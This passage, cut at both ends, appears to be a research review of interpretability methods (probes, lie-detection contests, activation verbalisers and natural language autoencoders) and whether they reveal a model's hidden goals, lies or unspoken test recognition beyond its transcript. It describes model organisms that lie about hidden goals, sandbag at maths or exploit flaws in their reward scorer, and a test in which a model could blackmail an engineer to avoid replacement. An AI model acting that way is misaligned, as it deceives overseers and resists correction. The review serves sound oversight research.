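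Collecting more data makes this worse, because the leftover confounding is easier to detect in a larger sample. Westfall and Yarkoni calculated that, with equally noisy measures, the false-positive rate would be 48% for 3,000 observations and 76% for 30,000, even though they assumed weaker correlations in the larger sample. A narrow confidence interval around a conditional gain therefore doesn't rule out leftover confounding.

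This objection applies to Kirin's remaining 0.053, since proof depth and rule counts only coarsely measure how hard a puzzle is for this model. It also applies to Li and colleagues' multiple-choice gains. In Lugoloobi and colleagues' experiments, probes predict failure better than human difficulty ratings do, but they may only be better measures of difficulty for the model.

One remedy is to have the model answer each question many times and use its success rate on the other answers as the measure of difficulty. If the true success rate is $p$, the noise variance with $n$ answers is $p(1-p)/n$, so fifty answers give a tenth of the variance that five do. This requires graded answers to the same question, so it can help interpret a probe but not monitor new questions. Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which explicitly account for the noise in each measure.

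### Controlling for what the model already expresses

Putting output confidence in the baseline can cause the opposite error, which statisticians call over-control. Suppose a model forms an internal estimate of whether its answer is right, and its token probabilities express that estimate perfectly. The conditional gain of the hidden states over the probabilities will be zero, even though the hidden states contain the estimate and produce the probabilities.

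A researcher can't tell from the correlations alone whether controlling for a variable has removed part of the effect under study. *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* (2025) notes that the same statistical test applies whether the control variable is a cause or an effect of the predictor, and that the correlations can be identical either way. Here, question difficulty influences the hidden states, so controlling for it removes a rival explanation. But output confidence is computed from the hidden states, so controlling for it also removes part of what the researcher may be looking for.

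Li and colleagues' results show how large this part can be. When they removed the generation signals from the multiple-choice baseline, the gain rose from 0.029 to 0.257 for Qwen and from 0.060 to 0.222 for Llama. The combined detectors performed worse without these signals, so the larger gains don't reflect better detection. The smaller gain is the one to use when deciding whether to add a probe to a system that already records token probabilities and repeated samples. But it is far too low as a measure of the model's internal information about its own errors, because most of that information also reaches the output.

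Kirin's early probe added nothing measurable to a baseline that used the agreement, length and confidence of four finished answers to each question. The probe's advantage is that it needs only the first 48 tokens.

In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) asked three small models 784 factual questions, many about events after their training data ends. A model that doesn't know the answer can refuse or confidently give a wrong one (confabulate). Kazei probed the hidden state just before the first word of the response and compared the probe with the best of four baselines, which used only the question and not the model's output.

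The probe distinguished refusals from confabulations more accurately than the best baseline, by 7.4 percentage points for Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3 for Gemma 2 2B. For Llama 3.2 3B the margin was 2.2 points, within the noise. This may be another ceiling effect, since Llama refused 97.5% of the later-event questions it failed, so the date in a question almost settles whether it will refuse. On two other question sets, its margin was 18–25 points. (Kazei subtracts the baseline's accuracy instead of conditioning on it, and picks the probe's best layer, so margins of a point or two mean little.)

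The pattern was different for correct answers. Qwen's probe beat the question-based baselines by about 3 points or less on Kazei's questions, while Llama's probe beat them by 21–25 points on PopQA and TriviaQA. Because the baselines don't include token probabilities, the margin for Llama's probe may partly reflect the model's output confidence.

For refusals, we can be fairly sure the probe overlaps with the output. Nearly all of Qwen's refusals began with words like "As of my knowledge cutoff", and the ten tokens the probe's direction most favoured were all spellings of "as". In 60 cases that Kazei examined more closely, all 30 refusals opened with a typical refusal word, compared with 3 of the 30 confabulations. The first word alone would therefore separate the two groups very well, and the probe would probably add little to a baseline that included that word's probability.

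The hidden state does carry information about the refusal. When Kazei pushed the state strongly along the probe's direction, 97% of the confabulations began with a refusal word. Only 30% ended as actual refusals, so the direction controls the opening more than the whole response.

Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, applied the crossed design to confidence instead of prompt format. Lu sampled eight answers to each question from four models and kept one right and one wrong answer wherever both occurred. In a separate turn, each model judged whether its answers were correct, and Lu kept only the pairs in which both judgements were confident. The informative cases are right answers that the model rejects and wrong answers that it endorses. A probe for correctness should score the rejected right answers higher, while a probe for the model's own judgement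 should score the endorsed wrong answers higher.

Lu computed an ordinary correctness direction by subtracting the average for wrong answers from the average for right ones. Lu fitted it on one subject (mathematics or film actors) and tested it on the other. In all eight comparisons, it gave higher scores to the wrong answers that the model endorsed. Difficulty can't explain this, because each question contributed one right and one wrong answer to the averages. When Lu separated correctness from the model's judgement of its own answers, the self-judgement direction transferred between subjects in every case, while the correctness direction always scored below chance. The contrast remained after Lu adjusted for the probability and length of the response.

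Lu's test is hard to pass because the model's stated judgement is wrong in all the conflicting cases. Any signal the model relied on for its judgement must point the wrong way in these cases, so a probe can pass only by finding a sign of correctness that the model does not express. The results are good evidence that these probes found no such sign that generalises across subjects. They don't count against using the probes where the model's judgement is usually right, because a probe that follows that judgement will also predict correctness.

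## Lies that the transcript alone does not reveal

Researchers who build lie detectors usually count a statement as a lie if the model believes it is false. In most test sets, the lies are also factually false and the honest answers are correct, so falsity is a proxy for lying. A reader who knows the facts can score well at spotting lies without learning anything about what the model believes.

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, built one such test from trivia questions. They kept only questions that a model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, which is evidence that it knows the answer, and then prompted it to lie. This sensible precaution makes each lie a wrong answer to a question with a known right answer, so a fact-checker could find most of the lies. A probe could also find them by detecting only whether a sentence is true, a possibility that a later section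 discusses.

In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained linear probes on pairs of prompts that told a model either to be honest or to deceive. They reported catching at least 96% of deceptive responses at a 1% false-positive rate. When Cooney and colleagues repeated the work with the threshold set on whole responses, the probe caught 73.2%. They could match the original figure only by copying an apparent discrepancy in the released code, which set the threshold from the scores of single tokens.

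### A contest between text and internals

In July 2026, 19 teams competed to build the best lie detector in a contest called Aletheia's Quest. The suspect models came from three families and had 27 to 120 billion parameters. In one track, detectors could read the conversation, question the suspect model and consult a small judge model, Qwen 3.5 9B. In the other track, they could also use the suspect model's internals, meaning its activations and output probabilities.

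EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, led both leaderboards for most of the month. In its text method, the judge first answered the user's question from its own knowledge, with the suspect's reply hidden. The judge then rewrote the reply as a list of factual claims and decided whether it was honest or deceptive. EleutherAI asked for this decision twice, with the two options in opposite orders, to cancel any preference for one position. The method is largely fact-checking, and EleutherAI questions how far it counts as lie detection.

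The method with internals mostly reused the text method. EleutherAI added a self-assessment by showing the suspect model its own conversation as if someone else had produced it and asking whether the last reply was accurate and honest. The relative probability of "no" and "yes" had the same weight as the judge's score. A linear probe contributed only when the conversation involved tools and the judge found no claims to check.

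These are the AUROCs on the contest's two validation datasets, Iris and Notus:

| Dataset and suspect model | Text only | With internals |
|---|---|---|
| Iris, Nemotron | 0.976 | 0.987 |
| Iris, Qwen | 0.967 | 0.992 |
| Iris, Gemma | 0.956 | 0.983 |
| Notus, Nemotron | 0.923 | 0.905 |
| Notus, Qwen | 0.872 | 0.932 |
| Notus, Gemma | 0.859 | 0.871 |
| Mean | 0.926 | 0.945 |

The difference of 0.019 tells us little about hidden activations, because most of what the second method added was the suspect's own yes-or-no answer. About half of the total gain comes from Qwen on Notus. This fits EleutherAI's observation that asking a model to judge its own conversations worked very well for Qwen but not for Gemma or Nemotron. Both methods also went through weeks of tuning against this leaderboard, and the final ranking depends on test data that the organisers kept hidden. (Another team overtook EleutherAI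 on the last day, with about 0.95 from text and 0.97 with internals.)

Probes did badly on their own. The organisers' three baseline probes had mean AUROCs between 0.565 and 0.644, compared with 0.758 for their simple text judge. After the contest, EleutherAI ran five of its own linear probes on 28 deception datasets. Each did very well on some datasets and significantly worse than chance on at least one other. Scoring well below chance means the probe is tracking something real, such as how terse a reply is, whose relation to lying changes from one setting to another.

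### When every reply is the same

If judges catch lies by checking claims, removing the claims might stop them. EleutherAI tested this with Gemma 3 27B as the model being judged. It asked Gemma several hundred trivia questions five times each, and kept 60 that Gemma always got right and 60 that it always got wrong. It then paired every question with the same reply, "I'm sorry, I don't know the answer to that one." This reply is false for the first 60 questions and true for the other 60, so its wording can't reveal whether it is true.

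Three judge models from different families still reached AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.76. To find out how, EleutherAI removed the reply and asked Qwen 3.5 9B whether it knew the answer to the question. Its responses predicted the labels about as well as the judges did. Whether Qwen could answer the question correctly was a better predictor, with an AUROC of about 0.82.

If Qwen is simply right or wrong on each question, we can work out what 0.82 means. Let $a$ be the share of questions it answers correctly among those Gemma knew, and $b$ the share among those Gemma didn't know. Counting ties as half, the AUROC is

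$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1 + a - b),$$

so $a - b$ is about 0.64. Qwen might, for example, answer 42 of the 60 questions that Gemma knew and only 4 of the 60 that it didn't. Language models learn from heavily overlapping text, so a question that one finds easy is usually easy for another. When one of these two models didn't know an answer, the other didn't know it either about 96% of the time, although the average rate of not knowing was only about 23%.

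The judge's knowledge is therefore a proxy for the suspect's knowledge. EleutherAI controlled for it by comparing questions the judge knew only with each other, and did the same for questions it didn't know. The remaining separation was not distinguishable from chance. This is weak evidence that nothing else was involved, because even a test on all 120 conversations would reliably detect only an AUROC of about 0.63 or more, and splitting them by what the judge knows leaves fewer to compare. Another control also suggests that nothing else was involved, since the judges were at chance when the denials concerned the suspect itself and there was no outside fact to know.

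Making the replies identical removed every clue in the reply, but the questions still differed. Only the stricter design, which also fixes the question and changes nothing but the model, would limit every judge of the text to an AUROC of exactly 0.5. Gemma also didn't write the replies, so the experiment measures what judges can infer and not how models lie.

### Contextual and introspective falsehoods

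*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the safety research organisation FAR.AI, distinguishes two kinds of statement that a model believes to be false. A contextual falsehood is one where the conversation contains evidence of the lie. For example, if a tool reports that a program failed its tests and the model tells the user that it passed, anyone who reads the whole transcript can see the lie. All other cases are introspective falsehoods, for which the label depends on knowing something about the model, as when a model with a hidden goal denies having one.

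For introspective falsehoods, Hollinsworth and colleagues accept two kinds of evidence of what a model believes. Either the model reliably gives one answer until some pressure makes it give another, or it learned the belief because its training required it. They call well-known facts a "pseudo-contextual" special case, because one hardly needs to know which model is speaking. Most of the contest's lies would fall in this category.

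Contextual falsehoods are much easier to label in bulk than introspective ones, so the question is whether a probe trained on the first kind also works on the second. The training set, FIBS, has 163,016 conversations. About three-quarters end with a follow-up such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a reply of yes or no. "Yes" is honest after an honest answer and a lie after a deceptive one, and "no" is the reverse. The set includes all four combinations, so neither the first answer nor the final word determines the label on its own.

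The main probe, called the axial probe, is itself a small neural network. It reads six layers of activations across the last question and reply. To score a conversation, Hollinsworth and colleagues append "Did you respond truthfully?", fill in the answer "Yes." and then the answer "No.", and subtract:

$$s = g(\text{Yes}) - g(\text{No}),$$

where $g$ is the probe's output. Any influence that raises both outputs equally cancels.

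They tested two kinds of belief that the transcript doesn't state. In the first test, they asked a model a multiple-choice question ten times and kept the question only if the model gave the same answer every time. They then gave the model a hint that the answer key marked a certain option as correct. If the hint made the model argue for an option it otherwise never chose, its later claim that it would have answered the same way without the hint was a lie. For nearly all the larger models, the axial probe's AUROC was close to 1. They removed the model's reasoning from the text before scoring, which matters because, in the models they checked, the reasoning mentioned the hint in 98–100% of the deceptive cases but only 60–74% of the honest ones.

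The second test used politically sensitive questions that models developed in China sometimes answer falsely. With the follow-up question, all four probe designs scored at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest.

Neither test shows that activations reveal something a well-informed reader of the text could not know. In the first, the answer a model always gives will usually be the right one, so a judge that knows the subject can often tell when the model has switched to another answer, as Qwen could with the trivia questions. In the second, the labels came from another language model that read the answers. The text would be less useful in the situation Hollinsworth and colleagues have in mind, where every available judge shares the same censorship.

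### The same denial from two models

Hidden goals make a better test because general knowledge doesn't help. The models are "model organisms", which researchers train to have an unwanted trait. Cooney and colleagues made seven of the models that Hollinsworth and colleagues used. One secretly assumes that the user is a woman, another that the user is a man, and others invent academic citations or give wrong answers to maths questions in English. Each denies its trait when asked.

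A fine-tuned model may have learned such a denial as a reflex, as Smith and colleagues warned, so Cooney and colleagues checked whether the trained belief affected other tasks. When they asked the "female user" model to translate a sentence about going to the bakery into French, it used feminine forms for the speaker. The gender models fine-tuned from the newer of their two base models behaved consistently with the trained belief in 78% of such unfamiliar tasks.

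Hollinsworth and colleagues then compared two organisms that both deny the same goal. For one the denial is true and for the other it is a lie. After they removed the reasoning, the two sets of transcripts had the same structure, and the axial probe separated them with an AUROC of 0.995. With a threshold carried over from other data, it caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials. A judge that saw only the question and a denial in the same words would have nothing to go on. (The two models may still word their denials slightly differently, which a blind baseline on the same transcripts could check.)

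However, different weights give the two models different activations on every text, so the probe could be detecting traces of fine-tuning. A simple model shows what it would take to rule this out. Write the score of model $i$'s denial of goal $j$ as

$$s_{ij} = \lambda L_{ij} + m_i + t_j + r_{ij},$$

where $L_{ij}$ is 1 if the denial is a lie and 0 otherwise, $m_i$ is the effect of model $i$'s fine-tuning on everything it processes, $t_j$ is the effect of the question's topic, and $r_{ij}$ is an extra effect on topics that the model's fine-tuning covered. We want to know whether $\lambda$ is positive. Comparing two models on one goal removes $t_j$ but leaves the other two effects. Subtracting the "No." score from the "Yes." score removes them only if they raise both outputs equally.

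### True and false goals within one model

Comparing denials within one model removes $m_i$. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked each organism about its own goal and about goals that only the other organisms have. They excluded questions such as "Do you have any undisclosed triggers?", since every organism would be lying if it denied this. They trained a separate probe for each organism on its activations from the FIBS conversations. Fine-tuning therefore affected the honest and dishonest training examples alike, and the training labels were unrelated to the organism's goal.

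| Hidden behaviour | Axial probe, AUROC | Self-report, AUROC | Lies the probe caught at 2% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotes a fictional company, Bird Labs | 1.00 | 0.99 | 94% |
| Steers users away from harming animals | 0.94 | 0.92 | 50% |
| Flatters researchers from one company | 0.91 | 0.85 | 42% |
| Invents citations | 0.91 | 0.86 | 37% |
| Promotes itself | 0.90 | 0.91 | 17% |
| Assumes the user is a man | 0.83 | 0.96 | 25% |
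| Assumes the user is a woman | 0.81 | 0.97 | 48% |
| Underperforms at maths | 0.63 | 0.72 | 5% |

Topic alone can't explain these results. If the score depended only on $t_j$, the AUROCs would average roughly 0.5 across all the organisms, because a high AUROC requires questions about citations to score above questions about gender for the citation model and below them for the gender models. The actual average is 0.87.

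The effect $r_{ij}$ is harder to exclude, because a model's fine-tuning data contained many denials of its own goal and few or none of the other goals. A probe that detected rehearsed denials would produce the same table. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained the Bird Labs model for a relevant comparison. When the system prompt marks the user as an enterprise customer, the model steers questions about graphics processors towards renting from Bird Labs and denies doing so. When the prompt marks the user as a free customer, the model behaves like the original model, so the same denial is true. Only one line of the prompt changes, and the weights stay the same.

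For enterprise users, the probe separated denials of the Bird Labs goal from honest denials of other goals with an AUROC of 0.997. For free users, the AUROC was 0.745. The probe flagged 2% of the denials to free users at the threshold that caught 94% of the lies to enterprise users. The probe is therefore not simply detecting a fine-tuned model or a question about Bird Labs.

The 0.745 is still well above chance, although none of those denials should be lies. Either the goal remains slightly active for free users or the probe also responds to something other than lying. Fine-tuning could also have changed the activations less for free users, because it trained the model to imitate the original model for them. A probe that measured how far the activations had moved from the original would then also score enterprise denials higher than free-user denials. The model's password could help test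 this, since it makes the model admit the goal to enterprise users in 99 of 100 cases. A lie detector should give those admissions a low score, while a detector of fine-tuning or of an active goal might not.

The probe compares less well with self-report, which is measured by how strongly the model's output probabilities favour "no" over "yes" when it is asked whether it responded truthfully. Self-report has a median AUROC of 0.913, against 0.908 for the axial probe, and does much better on the two gender models. Hollinsworth and colleagues compare the two as separate detectors, so we don't know whether adding the probe would improve a baseline that already included self-report. Their results show that the model carries information about its hidden goal that the transcript lacks, but they don't show that getting this information requires looking at the activations.

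The maths model is the clearest failure. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that it may not fully believe it has the goal, since its reasoning tends to use phrases like "I am trained to underperform" rather than describe underperforming as something it does. When they put an example of the hidden behaviour earlier in the conversation, the AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. But the lies then followed a wrong answer to a maths question, while the honest denials followed questions from other subjects. A reader could use this difference to tell them apart, so the higher score is not evidence of information missing from the transcript.

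### An earlier negative result with the same models

Cooney and colleagues had tested the same seven organisms, along with versions built on an older base model, and found that probes did poorly. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing scores 0.5. The median for a probe built by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' method fell from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52 on the organisms. Cooney and colleagues' own probe, which reads the model's answer to "did you lie in the last message?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65.

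Some of this collapse comes from the thresholds, which Cooney and colleagues set to flag 1% of ordinary responses. The median AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, was 0.75 for both probes. To separate the effect of training from the type of lie, they also gave untrained models the gender secret through a system prompt. Their own probe then scored 0.85 in balanced accuracy, so fine-tuning may well explain its decline on the trained models. The older method was near chance even with the prompted secret, so it seems to fail on this type of lie however the model learned the secret.

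Hollinsworth and colleagues report a median AUROC of 0.94 against Cooney and colleagues' 0.75. For this comparison, though, their probe read the conversation with the model's reasoning included. They had kept only lies whose reasoning revealed the goal, so the text gave the lie away. The last column below averages their results with the reasoning removed:

| Organisms | Cooney and colleagues' probe | Axial probe, with reasoning | Axial probe, without reasoning |
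|---|---|---|---|
| Four with varied goals | about 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Two gender models | about 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| Maths model | about 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.63 |

Without the reasoning, the improvement appears only in the four models in the first row. The training data, the questions and the base models also differed. Hollinsworth and colleagues estimate that the probe's design accounts for roughly half or more of the 0.19 gap, depending on the layer used for comparison, and they haven't separated the other causes. The honest answers could be one of them. For the gender models, Cooney and colleagues used questions such as whether the model knows the user's age, which are much closer in topic to the lies than denials about citations or cloud computing are, so it is harder to tell honest answers from lies by topic alone.

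Both groups needed independent evidence that a model was lying, and both took it from the model's written reasoning. Cooney and colleagues point out that this is circular, because establishing what a model believes is already a form of lie detection. It also favours detectors that read the reasoning. One such judge had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the organisms, partly because Cooney and colleagues had discarded the cases in which the reasoning didn't show the belief. The remaining lies are ones that some method can already detect, and probes may do worse on a model whose reasoning never mentions what it is hiding.

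## Verbal descriptions of activations beyond the input text

A probe scores one property that the researcher chose in advance. Activation verbalisation is more open-ended. A second language model, the verbaliser, receives activations from the model under study (the subject model) and describes them in words or answers questions about them.

Suppose a prompt mentions someone called Alice, and a researcher asks the verbaliser which country she comes from. The answer may reflect the subject model's knowledge of Alice. But the activations may have conveyed only that her name was in the prompt, and the verbaliser may have answered from its own knowledge. The proxies are therefore the input text and the verbaliser's knowledge. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tried to rule out both. (This is a different Li from the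 one who studied errors on cybersecurity tasks.) They call information privileged if inspecting a model's internal states can reveal it but prompting the model cannot.

The tests covered two methods. Patchscopes needs no training. It copies the activation of a single token into the verbaliser while the verbaliser reads a prompt such as "The name of the city is". Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) fine-tunes the verbaliser to answer questions about activations, and gives it the activations of every token at one layer.

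### A baseline without activations

Earlier work had evaluated both methods on simple facts, such as a country's currency or the constellation a star belongs to. Li and colleagues used six kinds of fact, with the same model as subject and verbaliser. For the baseline, they gave that model the original text and the question but no activations. These are the average accuracies:

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
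|---|---|---|
| LIT | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

A high score on this benchmark is therefore not evidence of privileged information. The verbaliser may still use what the subject model knows, but no score could show whose knowledge produced an answer, because both roles used the same model and so had the same knowledge.

### Rebuilding the input from the activations

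The verbaliser never sees the input text, so the text can explain its answers only if the activations preserve enough of that text. Li and colleagues checked this with an inversion test. They trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to rebuild the input from activations at layer 15, then gave the rebuilt text and the question to an ordinary copy of Llama, without any activations.

Answers from text rebuilt from all tokens' activations averaged 0.64, the same as LIT. Text rebuilt from one token's activation was worse, and the average fell to about 0.3, compared with 0.38 for Patchscopes. But Patchscopes gets one attempt for each layer of the verbaliser and counts as right if any succeeds. With a single attempt, it averaged about 0.1.

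Li and colleagues write that inversion always wins when both methods use a single layer, but in their own results LIT at layer 15 did better on athletes' positions (0.68 against 0.58) and sports (0.83 against 0.76). The test still shows that a verbaliser could get most of these scores by recovering the text and answering from it, though not that verbalisers actually do this.

### Facts that only the subject model knows

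To separate the two models' knowledge, Li and colleagues invented people and fine-tuned the subject model on their biographies. In one dataset, each person's country, favourite food and other attributes suit the name, so a reader could guess some of them. In another, they shuffled the attributes among the people. In a third, the attributes are invented too. The table gives accuracies for Llama, averaged over six attributes:

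| Dataset | Text only | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes that suit the name | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Shuffled attributes | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Invented attributes | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

For country of origin, LIT fell from 0.72 to 0.03 when the attributes no longer suited the names. Given activations from the model trained on shuffled biographies, the verbaliser's answers matched the original attributes more often than the ones that model had learned. It was mostly guessing from the name. (Patchscopes' 0.12 comes largely from sports and board games, where there are few plausible answers and it has many attempts.)

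The zeros in the last row are harder to interpret, because the verbaliser would have had to produce made-up words it had never seen, and the attributes may not have been present in the activations it received. In a follow-up with at most ten possible values per attribute, a linear probe trained on the activations averaged only 0.25, where random guessing would score at least 0.1.

The follow-up also gives the clearest evidence that verbalisers use their own knowledge. Li and colleagues trained the verbaliser on the invented biographies as well, and LIT's average rose to 0.24. They then replaced the subject model with one that had not been trained on the biographies, and LIT averaged 0.27, even though none of the correct answers could have come from the subject model. The verbaliser either recalled the biographies from its own training or guessed from a short list of values. The 0.24 average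 is therefore not evidence that it extracted knowledge from the subject model.

Verbalisers trained on more varied tasks may do better. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), they recovered biographical facts that a model had learned in fine-tuning and that weren't in the input. However, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* attributes many of their apparent successes on other tasks to "text inversion". Oracles are trained mostly to predict the tokens near an activation, so they can answer by paraphrasing the nearby text.

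### Natural language autoencoders

All the trained verbalisers above learned from questions with known answers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic, May 2026) presents a method that doesn't need them. It trains two copies of the subject model together. The verbaliser receives one activation $h$ and writes a description $z$ of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor, which has only the layers up to the one that produced $h$, reads $z$ and outputs an estimate $\hat{h}$. Training rewards the pair for making $\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2$ small. The usual score is $R^2$, the share of the variance in the activations that the reconstruction explains. Always guessing the average activation would score 0, and the trained autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

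Nothing in this objective requires readable English. To encourage it, they first trained both copies on summaries that another model, Claude Opus 4.5, had written of the text before each activation. They also penalised the verbaliser for drifting too far from its earlier style. The summaries alone brought the score to 0.3–0.4, so descriptions of the input can partly rebuild an activation.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the two copies had developed a private code. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, which suggests that the score depends mostly on the ordinary meaning of the words. The descriptions often made false claims about the input, and further training didn't make this rarer. Broad themes were more reliable than details, so the researchers recommend reading descriptions for themes and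 checking any hypothesis by other means.

One check is to edit a description and see whether the subject model's behaviour changes to match. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet, and the description at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. Researchers changed "rabbit" and related words to fit "mouse", ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the results to the model's activations. The model then ended the couplet as the edit implied about half the time. This is good evidence that the edited words correspond to something that affects the output, but most descriptions aren't tested this way.

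### Unspoken recognition of a test

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the method to look for cases where Opus 4.6 recognised a test without saying so. They described the activations at 50 random tokens of each response, and counted the response as aware if a grader found a reference to being tested in any of the descriptions. In one test, where the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced, a description read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

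The rate exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never mentioned being tested. The method also flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of them conversations about designing evaluations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat this 4% as the noise level. But 2 in 50 is compatible with a true rate from about 0.5% to 14%, so a rate just above 5% on an evaluation is hard to distinguish from noise.

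Nobody can observe directly whether the model believes it is being tested. They therefore changed the conditions in three ways that should affect such a belief:

- They compared evaluations with real use, and found higher rates on evaluations.
- They rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic. The rate fell or stayed the same on all of them, although several differences were within the noise.
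- They added a direction for "being tested" to the model's activations, or subtracted it. The rate rose and fell accordingly.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the method can detect unspoken test recognition. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) objects that a state encoding artificiality or benchmark formatting would respond in the same way. The objection is strongest for the first two comparisons, because both change the prompt, and prompt format is a proxy for test recognition. The published example of a realistic rewrite removes a chemistry question's lettered options and adds a chatty opening. Some of the descriptions counted as showing test awareness also refer to format, such as "Consistent with swebench task format" (SWE-bench is a programming benchmark), which a person could say from reading the prompt.

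Adding the direction is better evidence that the descriptions depend on the activations, because the prompts stay the same. But the direction comes from comparing a prompt that announces a test with one that doesn't. The verbaliser may be reporting a topic that the experimenters inserted, so the result does not show what the model represents without the insertion.

### What accurate reconstruction shows

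Reconstruction does not by itself answer the objection to verbalisers. A description that allows someone to rebuild an activation must contain information about it, but all of that information could come from the input text, since the activation is a function of that text. The reconstructor begins as a copy of the layers that computed the activation, so if the description were the input word for word, it could in principle repeat the computation and score 1.

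Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call this "input inversion". They observed some verbatim quotation, but point out that the descriptions can't copy the full input because the training contexts were longer than the descriptions can be. Even a partial copy can help considerably in reconstructing the activations. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained a reconstructor for Qwen3-8B on only the last 12 tokens of the input, with no description. It scored 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for an autoencoder whose verbaliser read the activations at 12 positions. The difference of about 0.16 could come from earlier parts of the text as easily as from the model's processing.

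Better reconstruction doesn't guarantee more useful descriptions. Bazzani and Mossing found that, late in training, reconstruction kept improving while descriptions became less likely to mention a plausible method for the maths problem the model was solving.

A description can also be specific enough to identify an activation and still be wrong about it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) used a released reconstructor to score competing descriptions of the same activation. The autoencoder's own description scored higher than descriptions of activations from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. It scored higher than versions with one claim changed to something false only 60.2% of the time, which is 1.5 standard errors above chance in a sample of 35. These false claims were about the conversation, which anyone can check. The experiment didn't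 test claims about the model's beliefs or plans, which matter most for oversight.

### Comparisons that control for the text

A direct way to control for the text is to measure how much the descriptions help a capable language model that already has the text. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 predict whether a given edit to a prompt would change another model's behaviour, and checked its predictions by running the edited prompts. Opus had either the transcript alone or the transcript plus up to five queries to an interpretability tool. None of the tools (natural language autoencoders, activation oracles and sparse autoencoders) improved its predictions for either of the two subject models.

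The descriptions usually mentioned both the behaviour and the feature of the prompt that caused it, but almost never connected them. Of the claims where the edit did change the behaviour, the autoencoder's output stated the causal link for only 0.6%. This is a hard test, because an activation recorded on one prompt may hold little information about what the model would do on another, so the result doesn't rule out gains for properties of the model's current state.

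The gain also depends on the model reading the text. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to infer a writer's age group or native language, or the period in which a book was written. Under almost every wording of the question, Qwen was more accurate with descriptions of its own activations than with the text. Opus 4.8, given only the text, was much more accurate than Qwen was with either. The descriptions therefore gave Qwen information it couldn't report when asked about the text, but a stronger model could infer the answers without them. Some of Qwen's improvement may also come from the training summaries, which were written by a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Training a second copy of Qwen on the same summaries, with the text as input instead of the activations, would show how much.

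Comparing models on identical text controls for anything a reader could infer from the text. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used four base models, each fine-tuned into three versions, with one concealing the word "moon", one "ship" and one "snow". The three versions of a model received the same prompt, and the verbaliser had trained only on the original model, so neither the prompt nor its training could indicate which word a version was concealing. Its descriptions named the correct word at 14–27% of token positions and another version's word at no more than 2.8%.

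If some of those positions fall in the models' replies, hints in the replies could explain part of the difference. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) addresses this by describing how a fine-tuned model's activations differ from the original model's. It reports that the descriptions can reveal what the fine-tuning was for before the model has produced any tokens. The most informative positions come before the user's prompt, where the text contains no clue about the fine-tuning.

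These are the best grounds for thinking that verbal descriptions can go beyond the text. The evidence from Anthropic's audit of a deliberately misaligned model is harder to interpret. An auditing agent with an autoencoder but no access to the training data worked out that the model was exploiting known flaws in the system that scored its training. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had started the verbaliser as a copy of the misaligned model, so it could have drawn on knowledge in its own weights. When they trained an autoencoder on a later layer, its descriptions mentioned some of the model's individual biases but not the scoring system, which suggests that the activations mattered. A direct test would be to give the same verbaliser activations from a version of the model without the hidden goal.

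The same design could test the claim about test recognition. Researchers could fine-tune two copies of a model, teaching one that a neutral phrase appears only in tests and the other that it appears only in real use. Both copies would read the same prompt containing the phrase, and a verbaliser trained on the original model would describe their activations. If its descriptions mentioned a test for the first copy but not the second, neither the prompt's format nor the verbaliser's own guess could explain the difference.

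## Truth beyond how likely a sentence is

Several research groups have looked for a truth direction, a direction in a model's activations that separates true statements from false ones, partly because it might expose a model that asserts something it represents as false. The main proxy for truth is likelihood, the probability that a language model assigns to a sentence. After "The city of Paris is in", a model assigns "France" a far higher probability than "Japan", because that is how the sentence usually continues in its training text. A probe that detects only likely sentences could therefore be mistaken for one that detects truth.

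### Sentences that are true but unlikely

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used negation to pull the two apart. The most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in" is still France, so the likely sentence is now false. They wrote simple statements about cities and Spanish words, added negated versions, and correlated each statement's truth with the log probability that Meta's Llama 2 70B gave it:

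| Statements | Correlation between truth and log probability |
|---|---|
| A city is in a country | 0.85 |
| A city is not in a country | −0.63 |
| A Spanish word means an English word | 0.95 |
| A Spanish word does not mean an English word | −0.89 |

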